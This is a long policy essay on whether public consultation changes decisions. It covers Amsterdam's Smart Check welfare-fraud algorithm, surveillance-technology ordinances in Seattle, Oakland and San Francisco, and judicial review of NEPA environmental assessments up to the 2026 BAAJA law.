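Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared guidance from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International, with company practice. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving people outside the company to give them more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking each about one system, and interviewed ten of them.

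Of the 130 respondents, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people in developing it. For the general public, 28% said their system affected them and 4% had involved them. Far more respondents, 58%, had involved typical end users.

The 11% is a share of all respondents, including those who thought their system affected only its users. It is fairer to count only the 42 who knew that their system affected other people, and 6 of them (14%) had involved any of those people. Of the other 88 respondents, 8 had. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that being affected made no difference to whether people were involved. With numbers this small, their test could have missed a real difference. That limitation does not change the finding that 36 of the 42 developers who knew their systems affected outsiders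 had not involved any of them.

When companies involved outsiders, they usually did so late. The most common methods were prototype testing and usability testing, which happen after the company has decided what to build. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with the people it would affect. One interviewee, in a technical job at a large software company, described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

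Only 11% of respondents said they involved people to give those affected some control, while 28% did it to meet legal requirements, the second-ranked reason. In regulated industries, 17% had involved affected non-users, compared with 5% elsewhere, though this gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both results suggest, but do not prove, that a legal duty would change what companies do.

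The sample was mostly European and 82% male, and 99 of the 130 respondents came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people who already cared about it, so the true rates may be lower. But a quarter of respondents had worked on AI for less than a year and may not have known whom their colleagues had consulted.

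### Smart Check in Amsterdam

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to choose the cases instead, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

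The project's history comes largely from a joint investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share.

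City staff trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers left out gender and nationality and chose a type of model that people can understand. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

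The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the plan. City staff presented it to the council in autumn 2021 and met with the council twice more, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, members thought it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of possible fraud. They objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications that later went through the live pilot would have been fraudulent.

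The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Members of the elected city council did not hear about the pilot until March 2023, the month officials planned to start it.

By then the city had tested the model on about a year's worth of earlier applications. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The Pulitzer Center's article and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* give the results of this test and the later pilot.

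| Who or what chose the cases | People more likely to come under suspicion wrongly |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (14% more likely than women), people without Dutch nationality (30% more likely than Dutch nationals), and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely as those with a Western one) |
| Corrected model, on earlier applications | Men, with little difference left by nationality |
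| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women (22% more likely than men) and Dutch nationals |

To correct the first model, the team made past errors by people with non-Western nationalities count for less in training and errors by people with Western ones count for more. This nearly closed the gap between nationalities, but it made the model more likely to flag parents wrongly.

The results also depended on how the city defined fairness. It wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by this measure it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But 39.6% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, so by that measure it was biased against Dutch applicants. The two measures gave opposite results because the model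 flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Which measure matters more can't be decided mathematically, and city officials chose the first because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People who had been through such an investigation would have had useful views on that choice.

The pilot ran in mid-2023. The model referred more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its referrals were barely more likely to uncover a real problem. Lighthouse Reports partly attributes this to the 0.56 threshold. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model predicted far too many problems. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of referrals, but the threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

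The city's account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account can establish whether the model was better than the caseworkers' screening, because it replaced that screening during the pilot and, as Lighthouse points out, the city could no longer compare the two.

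In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights expert who had been advising the city, urged it to abandon the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because he could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

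### How much the objection mattered

openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check. The Participation Council did change the design. But the city then spent another 20 months on a project that the council had told it to stop, and what ended it was the pilot's results. The project team wanted another year to improve the model. If the pilot had shown equal error rates, Smart Check would probably have continued, because the council's arguments about proportionality and democratic control would have been no stronger than they were in 2022, when the city overrode them.

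The objection may still have made the project easier to end. Groot Wassink told the city council that some parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm, and a written warning from benefit recipients would have strengthened that criticism. But the national government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal where an algorithm had helped to pick out suspects, so a Dutch politician would probably have known the risk already. On balance, the recipients' council seems to have improved the model a little and contributed modestly to the project's end.

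Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, and blamed emotion and fear of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, also said that everyone had been against it from the start. If so, the city should have asked the council in 2019 whether recipients wanted an algorithm at all, or would rather have the money spent on something else. Instead, it showed the council a model in 2021, after developing it for two years.

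Officials cannot safely guess what affected people think of an AI system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers rewarded accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

Stopping the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly suspected women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said stopping was "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet replied that the Participation Council had always called the old system discriminatory. But the city had asked for advice only on the algorithm, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

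The city abolished the council in January 2024. The repeal decision, the City of Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation which found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the dispute played a part, although the proposal to abolish the council came only weeks after the pilot ended. The City of Amsterdam's (2025) rules for a successor body bar former members of the Participation Council from being appointed, which excludes the recipients with the most practice in questioning an algorithm.

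### Surveillance ordinances in American cities

Several American cities require their departments to assess surveillance technology in public before using it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes the procedure in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A department publishes a report on the technology's uses, impacts and safeguards, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting and then votes. This goes further than NEPA, under which an agency can approve its own project after studying it. The paper recommends the same procedure for government algorithms.

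These ordinances are the closest existing equivalent to environmental review, but they do not always cover AI. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) argues that most American technology laws fail to address automated decision systems such as predictive policing. The ordinances also cover much simpler tools. Seattle's list once included a spotting scope that the electric utility used to read distant meters.

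Seattle's surveillance ordinance took effect in September 2017. For each technology, the city publishes a Surveillance Impact Report and takes public comments, and a Community Surveillance Working Group of outsiders writes its own assessment of the effects on privacy and civil liberties. The law also applied to equipment already in use, and reviewing the 28 technologies on the original list took until 2024. According to the City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*, the city council approved every group of reports.

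Despite strong opposition, in October 2024 the council also approved two newer systems that the police had proposed that year: 62 street cameras and a "real-time crime center", where staff combine video and other data on a map. The Urbanist, a local news site, reported that the Working Group worried that errors and bias would fall hardest on minorities, and that the police might add software that recognises objects and clothing, which it called a "slippery slope". The city's Office for Civil Rights also objected. Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck later said that most of the 282 pages of public comments showed mistrust of the technology.

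The mayor dropped a third proposal, for microphones that locate gunshots, in May 2024, seven weeks after the comment period closed. The register does not include a reason, so it is unclear whether the comments influenced the decision.

Seattle's procedure is weaker once a technology has been approved. Changing the technology's purpose or use requires another council vote but no new assessment by the Working Group. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025) lists five such changes. One of them extended number-plate readers to 360 police vehicles. In 2025 the Working Group only received notice of three others, including one on the cameras, which it had objected to less than a year earlier. The police could therefore start with a limited system, face the full review once, and expand later. The Urbanist reports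 that Katie Wilson, the next mayor, paused the expansion.

The ordinance does require the city's chief technology officer to include the Working Group's recommendations in an annual report and explain any disagreement. Outsiders have been less impressed with the city's responses in practice. Cynthia Spiess, a security researcher who had attended the meetings for years, told the South Seattle Emerald (*Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies*, 2023) that a letter from the officer to the city council left out all of the group's recommendations because the officer considered them already covered by police policy or the impact reports. She said that only one councilmember raised the matter.

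City staff concluded in 2025 that the ordinance was helping Seattle meet its racial justice goals. But the department that runs the process wrote that evaluation and also reported that other departments were struggling to collect data on whom the technologies affect. Without that data, nobody can tell whether the safeguards work. The city's inspector general has hired University of Pennsylvania academics to study how the police use the cameras, plate readers and crime center, and their findings should give a better answer.

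### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland, California, gives residents a stronger position. The nine volunteers on its Privacy Advisory Commission spent 18 months drafting the city's surveillance ordinance, which the city council adopted unanimously in 2018. The council may approve a technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* also mentions a ban on non-disclosure agreements, which stops suppliers from using contracts to withhold information from the commission.

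The commission had its clearest success with general rules. In 2021 it sponsored amendments to the ordinance, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) prohibits the city from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance technology, which identifies people by physical traits. Oakland had already banned face recognition in 2019. These rules barred the city from using whole types of AI, which no comment on an individual impact report achieved in Seattle.

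The commission has had less influence over equipment that the police already had and wanted to keep. Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates, so that police can search for where a car has been. When the Oakland police proposed a policy that would let them add private cameras to the network, the commission voted 4–2 against it, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. By then, news had emerged that police in other states were searching Flock data on behalf of immigration enforcement. In December 2025 the city council voted 7–1 to keep using nearly 300 of the cameras under a $2.25 million contract. The city had still not signed the contract by the following August, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026).

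The commission also struggled to get information. The campaign group Secure Justice sued the city, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on public participation in AI governance, attributes the failure to the lack of any full-time staff. The commission's nine members were volunteers and could not pursue police records full-time, however strong the ordinance was.

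The wider record from California is similar. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022) counted seven local ordinances of this type and found that councils acting under them had permanently rejected one proposal, sent several others back for more analysis or changes to the policy, and never ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had. This suggests that review usually leads to conditions rather than refusals. As with NEPA, though, nobody can count the ideas that departments dropped early to avoid a public argument.

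### Loosening and tightening the rules

Voters can also weaken these procedures. In March 2024 San Francisco passed Proposition E, which allows the police to use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for it. By then officers have come to rely on the equipment, and Oakland's experience suggests that a council will find it much harder to reject. Supporters wanted faster action against crime, and a year of real use gives legislators better evidence than a supplier's promises. But the people whose movements the police record during that year have no say beforehand.

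Two years later the pressure had reversed, and in October 2026 San Francisco tightened its rules on Flock data. A privacy advocate told Sturm (2026), in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*, that the changes would achieve little, and similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches. San Francisco's contract comes up for renewal in February 2027. Other Bay Area cities have ended their contracts, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026). *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that a San Diego city council committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel that city's contract.

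None of these cities needed a new impact report to reverse its decision. The difference since 2024 was public anger about what the cameras could do, including for immigration enforcement. The ordinances may have helped campaigners by making contracts and policies public, but elected officials had already heard many of the same objections and voted for the cameras anyway.

### Assessments led by communities

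In Amsterdam and the American cities, officials wrote the assessment and outsiders reacted to it. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which the New York research institute Data & Society launched in 2023, tries to involve communities in the assessment itself. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* lists among its pilots a "community red-teaming" of a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

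The method makes sense for a product like this because survivors know about dangers that an engineer may never consider. A developer might check that the chatbot gives the right number for a shelter, but a survivor might also ask what happens if her husband picks up the phone and reads the conversation. Outsiders can also test a chatbot by using it, without access to its code or training data, which they cannot do with a welfare model.

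The lab gives no results from this pilot, so there is no evidence yet on whether the developer fixed the problems that testers found. That is the important question because the lab cannot order a company to do anything. A developer can use this kind of assessment to learn what it missed, but it can also ignore the findings and release the chatbot unchanged.

### The charge of "participation washing"

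Critics call it "participation washing" when an organisation consults people to make a system look acceptable but gives them little or no chance to change it. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned machine learning researchers against the practice in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). The charge is easy to make because outsiders have difficulty telling whether an organisation that rejected advice was ever willing to take it.

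Consultations differ in who controls the process. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* compares Oakland's ordinance with the consultation that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, describes in its published FAQ. The county runs its own community engagement and treats the results as advice, whereas Oakland's council must by law consider the commission's recommendations before it acts. The council can still reject them, as it did over the Flock cameras, but it does so in a recorded vote.

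Another way is to check what the organisation tells everyone else. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, lists three impact assessments and describes the model as treating most groups more equally than the old method did. It marks the algorithm as out of use but omits that the Participation Council advised the city to stop and that bias came back in the pilot. A resident reading it would think the experiment had gone well. Even so, Amsterdam doesn't fully deserve the charge. It changed the model because of the advice, published an account of the council's reasons elsewhere, and gave journalists what they needed to find its mistakes. Its fault was inviting comments on the design after it had in effect decided to build the system.

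### Where advice changed a decision

The cases suggest what helps consultation work, but they cannot show how often it works, because there are few of them and campaigners, journalists or city staff wrote most of the accounts.

Organisations followed advice most readily when they had to give up little. Amsterdam could remove age from its model's variables and keep the model, and a Californian police department could accept a stricter policy and keep its equipment. Persuading an organisation to give up a whole project was much harder, especially when it had already spent money on it. Oakland's commission got predictive policing banned through a general rule, so the council did not have to reject a particular contract the police were waiting for.

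When a city gave up a system, someone in power had their own reason to do so. With the Flock contracts, public opinion had changed. Amsterdam had set a condition that Smart Check must not discriminate, and it ran a pilot that could show whether it did. The Participation Council had warned about bias, so the alderman could not easily explain that warning away once the results came in. The city had set no similar condition for the Council's other complaint, that the model was disproportionate. It had never said how much fraud Smart Check would have to find to justify scoring every applicant.

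## Challenging an environmental assessment in court

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city to stop work on Smart Check, but it could do nothing when the city carried on. In contrast, people who object to a project under NEPA have been able to sue since the early 1970s. Lawsuits gave agencies a reason to take comments seriously, but also held up some large projects for years. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, sharply limits who can bring these cases and what they can win.

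### How NEPA became enforceable

NEPA sets no limit on pollution and gives the public no general right to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains that most plaintiffs have relied instead on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people challenge the final decisions of federal agencies. Under the APA, a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or breaks the law. Because NEPA mainly required agencies to write a study, judges had to decide what counted as breaking it.

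In 1971, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, gave the first full account of how courts would enforce the National Environmental Policy Act. The case concerned a nuclear power station at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed such plants, required an environmental report with each application, but its hearing boards did not have to consider the report unless somebody raised an objection. Judge J. Skelly Wright asked why Congress would require a report that the boards could ignore, and the court ordered the Commission to rewrite its rules. Wright wrote that courts would seldom overturn an agency's final choice, but had to reverse a decision if the agency had not considered the environment fully and in good faith.

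Judges then needed a way to tell whether an agency had fully considered the consequences or only appeared to. They began asking whether it had taken a "hard look" at them, a phrase the Supreme Court adopted in 1976. A judge who knows nothing about rivers can still check whether the agency collected the relevant data, studied the main alternatives, and answered serious criticism with reasons that fit the evidence. For example, the agency might answer the commenter who noticed that its flood data left out two recent floods by explaining that a blocked culvert caused both and that the county has since replaced it. The study would then probably survive, even if the judge had doubts. If the agency replied only "comment noted", the study might fail.

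*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) limited what courts could require of agencies under NEPA. A company wanted to open a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The US Forest Service estimated that the resort might reduce the local mule deer herd by up to 15%, while state wildlife officials feared a loss of half. An appeals court told the Service to produce a complete plan for reducing the harm before it issued a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that NEPA required the Service to discuss ways to reduce the harm but not to adopt any. The justices added that, after a proper study, the Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd.

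The Tellico Dam in Tennessee shows the practical difference between a law that requires a procedure and one that limits what agencies may do. In 1972 a judge halted work because the Tennessee Valley Authority had not produced an adequate environmental impact statement, as NEPA requires. The Authority wrote one, and the judge let work resume the next year. Opponents later argued that the dam would wipe out the snail darter, a small endangered fish. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished dam under the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to wipe out an endangered species. NEPA had delayed the dam by less than two years, but the Endangered Species Act stopped it until Congress passed an exemption.

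### What a court could order

Before BAAJA, a judge who found a review flawed could send the decision back to the agency for correction (remand) and cancel it in the meantime (vacatur). The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026) notes that courts typically treated remand with vacatur as the "ordinary" remedy under the APA. Vacatur was not automatic, because judges weighed the seriousness of the flaw against the disruption that cancelling the approval would cause.

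A judge could also order work to stop, sometimes while the case was still going on. Such an order, called an injunction, was harder to get. In 2010, in a case about genetically engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court held that judges could not presume that a NEPA violation justified an injunction. Plaintiffs had to show, among other things, that without an injunction they would suffer harm that money could not repair.

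These remedies made it risky for an agency to ignore a good comment. When the Army Corps of Engineers allowed the Dakota Access oil pipeline to cross beneath Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, experts for the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe criticised its estimate of the spill risk, citing, for instance, the operator's safety record and leaks too small for the detection system to pick up. In March 2020 a judge ruled that the Corps had not resolved these criticisms and ordered a full environmental impact statement. That July he cancelled the permission for the crossing and ordered the company to drain the pipeline.

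The appeals court upheld the cancellation in 2021 but overturned the order to drain the pipeline, because the judge had not made the findings that an injunction requires. The Corps did not stop the oil either, so it kept flowing beneath the lake without valid permission. The tribe's experts had forced a new study, which the comment process alone had failed to do. But the tribe won after the company had finished building, when even canceling the permission had little effect on the pipeline.

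### Article 9 of the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention gives European courts a broader role. Under Article 9, members of the public concerned can challenge the "substantive and procedural legality" of a decision on a listed project. They can argue that the authority skipped a required step, as claimants can in the United States, and also that the approval itself breaks environmental law.

The second argument is persuasive in Europe because EU law sets substantive limits on many projects. Under the Habitats Directive, for example, an authority can normally approve a project only if it is satisfied that the project will not damage a protected site. The limit comes from the Directive, but the Convention lets a local group enforce it. In December 2011, after BUND had won the right to rely on habitat law in the *Trianel* case, a German court cancelled the permits for the Lünen power station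 because the authority had not properly assessed the effects on protected areas.

The station still opened in 2013, under new permits. Even in substantive review, a judge does not decide whether Germany needs another coal plant, and a developer who meets the legal standard on a second attempt may then build. American plaintiffs can also bring substantive claims under laws such as the Endangered Species Act or the Clean Water Act, and they often combine them with a NEPA claim. NEPA, however, covers almost any kind of effect, including noise and traffic, for which there may be no federal limit to enforce.

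Article 9 also requires "adequate and effective remedies", including injunctions where appropriate. European judges can overlook a procedural error that clearly did not affect the decision, but the CJEU held in 2013 that they cannot require the claimant to prove that the error affected it.

### How often people sue and how long it takes

Critics of NEPA lawsuits say they are constant, defenders say they are rare, and both have data. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) studied 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that challengers took about one in 450 NEPA decisions to court.

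In *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building of clean energy, reviewed 387 cases that federal appeals courts decided from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. Nonprofit groups brought 72% of the challenges, and ten organisations accounted for about a third of those. On average, a case ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review. Joule Post reports that, for energy projects alone, agencies won 71% of cases and the average delay was 3.9 years.

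These figures may overstate the delay that lawsuits cause. They measure the time from the review to the last ruling, which includes any months before anyone sued, and an agency or developer could legally go ahead during that time unless a judge intervened. The sample also contains only cases that reached an appeals court, so it leaves out suits that ended earlier. On the other hand, a lender may refuse to finance a pipeline while a judge could still cancel its permit, so even an unsuccessful lawsuit can stop construction without a court order.

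A July 2025 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, comes closer to measuring how long a lawsuit delays a project. According to Joule Post, it found that challengers sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 for the others.

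The 15-month gap is probably an overestimate of the effect of suing. Opponents choose which projects to challenge, and a wind farm beside a bird sanctuary would have had more trouble with its permits, neighbours and design even without a lawsuit. The litigation rates are also uncertain because there are so few projects of each type. Bennon and Wilson (2023) studied 355 energy and transport projects with impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018, and found lawsuits against about 28% of them. Nearly two thirds of the solar projects were challenged, roughly double the later estimate for solar.

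The low figure and the high ones are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Ruple and Race counted every NEPA decision, and the Council on Environmental Quality once estimated that about 95% of these were categorical exclusions, such as permission to repair a fence or repave a car park, which rarely lead to lawsuits. If 60 of 10,000 decisions were big projects with a full impact statement, a rate of one in 450 would mean that about 22 of the 10,000 ended up in court. If 15 of those 22 concerned the big projects, a quarter of the big projects would face a lawsuit, while the rate for all decisions would still be about 0.2%.

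So neither side can settle the argument by citing a single percentage. A rule that makes it harder to sue will change nothing for most agency decisions but a lot for dams, pipelines and big solar farms, which also have the most serious effects. Lawsuits do not explain most of the slowness in clean energy either. Adelman found in *Permitting Reform's False Choice* that fewer than 5% of American wind and solar projects needed a full federal review. Joule Post, which presents the delay argument sympathetically, reports that about 2,290 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting for a grid connection at the end of 2024, nearly twice the capacity of every existing American power plant. Changing the law on lawsuits cannot speed up the engineering studies those projects are waiting for.

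The threat of a lawsuit can slow an agency down even if no one sues. An official who expects a court challenge may add hundreds of pages to a study to protect it, and the public then has to read them. The Institute for Progress paper *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* argues that uncertainty about whether a suit will come, and how long it will last, raises borrowing costs and discourages developers from proposing marginal projects. This is plausible but hard to measure, and so is the number of bad projects that agencies may have dropped because they feared being sued.

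### *Seven County* and the retreat of the courts

The Supreme Court has never been as enthusiastic about NEPA as the lower courts. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge. In the case of the same name, decided in May 2025, the Court told the lower courts to be more lenient with agencies.

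A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board approved it after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the Board had not properly studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage in Utah or the effects of refining the oil on the Gulf Coast. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling, three of them on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject a railway on the basis of what other people did with the oil.

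The majority held that courts must show "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. An agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate, such as a future oil well. The majority also weakened the remedy for a flawed study. It wrote that such a study does not necessarily justify cancelling a permit unless there is reason to think that the agency might have rejected the project after a better study.

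This last point puts commenters in a difficult position. NEPA's main purpose was to make agencies find out things they did not know, and until an agency has studied a risk, it is hard to show that the findings would have changed its decision. A resident can point to missing flood data, but the agency can reply that it would have built the dam anyway.

*Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*, from Bloomberg Government, reports that appeals courts have largely deferred to agencies since the ruling. The Ninth Circuit, which hears the most disputes about public land, upheld a 2,500-acre logging project in Oregon and called its role in policing NEPA "a limited one". The DC Circuit upheld approval of a gas pipeline in Tennessee and said that the "era of searching NEPA Review" was over, or should be. Plaintiffs could still win in 2025 and most of 2026, but they had to show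 a more obvious agency mistake than before.

### What BAAJA changed

Senators introduced BAAJA in September 2026 as S. 5653. The Senate then put an amended version into H.R. 2347, a tax bill the House had already passed, and approved it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The House accepted that text unchanged on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, according to Joule Post. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that the President signed it two days later. The new rules on lawsuits do not all take effect in the same way.

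| | Before BAAJA | Under BAAJA | Applies to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to sue | Up to six years | 150 days | Lawsuits filed on or after 3 December 2026 |
| Issues | Any issue that somebody had raised with the agency | Only issues the plaintiff raised in her own comments | Projects whose comment period falls after 3 December 2026 |
| Harm | An actual or imminent injury | The same, "amounting to direct harm" | In force since 3 December 2026 |
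| Remedy | Vacatur or an injunction possible | Remand only, while the approval stands | In force since 3 December 2026 |
| Court | Usually a district court first | The appeals court for the region where the project is | In force since 3 December 2026 |

The time limit may matter least, though it looks the most drastic. In a memo on the bill as introduced, Bookbinder (2026), who opposed it, conceded that 150 days is more than enough for people who have followed a review to decide whether to sue. They also have less to write, since a case in an appeals court begins with a one-page petition instead of a full complaint. A resident who first hears of a project when construction starts may well be too late. The limit could also block challenges to older approvals. The day before the President signed the bill, the deadline for challenging a project approved in June 2026 was in 2032. If courts apply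 the limit as Joule Post describes it, that deadline had already passed by the day after the signing.

The rule about comments does more harm to ordinary people. Before BAAJA, anyone with standing could sue over a problem that someone else had raised, because the agency had already had a chance to respond. Under BAAJA, if an angler warns an agency about salmon and a neighbour complains only about blasting, the neighbour cannot sue over the salmon, even if the agency gives the angler a poor answer and only the neighbour can afford a lawyer. Bookbinder says that similar rules in two energy laws have long blocked people's claims in this way. Supporters of such rules can reply that an agency should not have to defend itself against someone who stayed silent when it asked for views.

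In 2015, by contrast, the CJEU ruled that Germany could not limit people challenging an environmental decision to the objections they had raised earlier with the authority, because EU law entitles them to a full review of the decision's legality. The American rule depends on there having been a comment period, but agencies often invite no comment when they apply a categorical exclusion. A court may decide that the rule does not apply to those projects, or that nobody can challenge them.

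Bookbinder complains that the bill did not define "direct harm," which is a new phrase. Courts already required an actual or imminent injury to the plaintiff, so judges may conclude that Congress wanted something more. In 2000, people who had stopped swimming in the Tyger River because they feared mercury had standing without proof that the river was harmed. A judge could now call that harm indirect, at least in a NEPA case, or could decide that "direct" adds nothing. No court has had time to rule on this yet.

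Remand without vacatur is the largest change. Under section 1110, the only remedy for a NEPA violation is "to remand, without vacatur or issuance of an injunction" (quoted in Sankar, 2026, *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*). A second memo by Bookbinder (2026) confirmed that the senators' amended version kept this rule. The court sends the study back to the agency for correction, and construction can continue in the meantime. Judges also cannot order a pause during the case because of a NEPA violation alone. The table's other start dates depend on when a plaintiff filed or when the comment period took place. Joule Post reports no such condition for this rule, so agencies will probably argue that it also covers cases already in court on 3 December.

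Some supporters said injunctions would remain available because BAAJA does not change the APA. Sankar, a lawyer at Earthjustice who previously defended NEPA cases for the government, thinks courts will almost certainly reject this argument. People enforce NEPA through the APA, so there is no separate APA lawsuit in which the old remedies could still apply. He seems right, since the clause would restrict almost nothing on the supporters' reading.

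Two further provisions limit what a plaintiff can gain even from a remand. According to Bookbinder, agencies need not consider scientific research published after they announce that they are preparing a review, even if somebody submits it before the comment deadline. Section 1401 also restricts federal agencies' power to revoke or materially change a permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026. Sankar argues that a corrected study could therefore show that a project is dangerous without leading to any change in its permit.

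The law firm Arnold & Porter reads section 1401 more narrowly. In a memo that C2ES Action (2026) commissioned and sent to Congress, its lawyers point to exceptions for court orders and for actions taken under any applicable law or regulation, and doubt that permits nobody knew about would escape review. C2ES Action campaigned for the bill, so the memo presents one side's argument, but it analyses the text that the Senate passed and the House accepted. The exception for court orders will not help a NEPA plaintiff much, because the court can no longer order the permit cancelled on NEPA grounds. In *After BAAJA, Earthjustice’s Work Really Begins*, Sankar (2026) expects years of lawsuits over undefined terms in section 1401, including "project" and "action".

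### The case for and against remand alone

Supporters of the bill believe that the old remedies did the environment more harm than good. C2ES Action says its modelling found that the bill would increase clean energy, lower electricity prices and cut carbon emissions from power generation. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the four sponsors, said his aim was more renewable projects (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). Someone who cares about the climate has reason to worry that a small group with a good lawyer can hold up a transmission line that would let several coal plants close.

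They also wanted protection from hostile governments. In *Senate Bipartisan Permit Reform Bill Would Upend Many Environmental Laws*, law professor Gerrard (2026) explains that the introduced bill would inhibit some of the actions President Trump had taken against wind and solar projects. It would equally inhibit a later president from acting against fossil fuel projects. Gerrard calls the bill "very bad" for groups that want to challenge projects in court.

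The size of the climate benefit is disputed. The sponsors relied on an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group. In its middle case, as Bookbinder reports it, annual power-sector emissions are 3% lower in 2040. That estimate excludes the effect of the permit protections, which also cover gas pipelines and coal mines.

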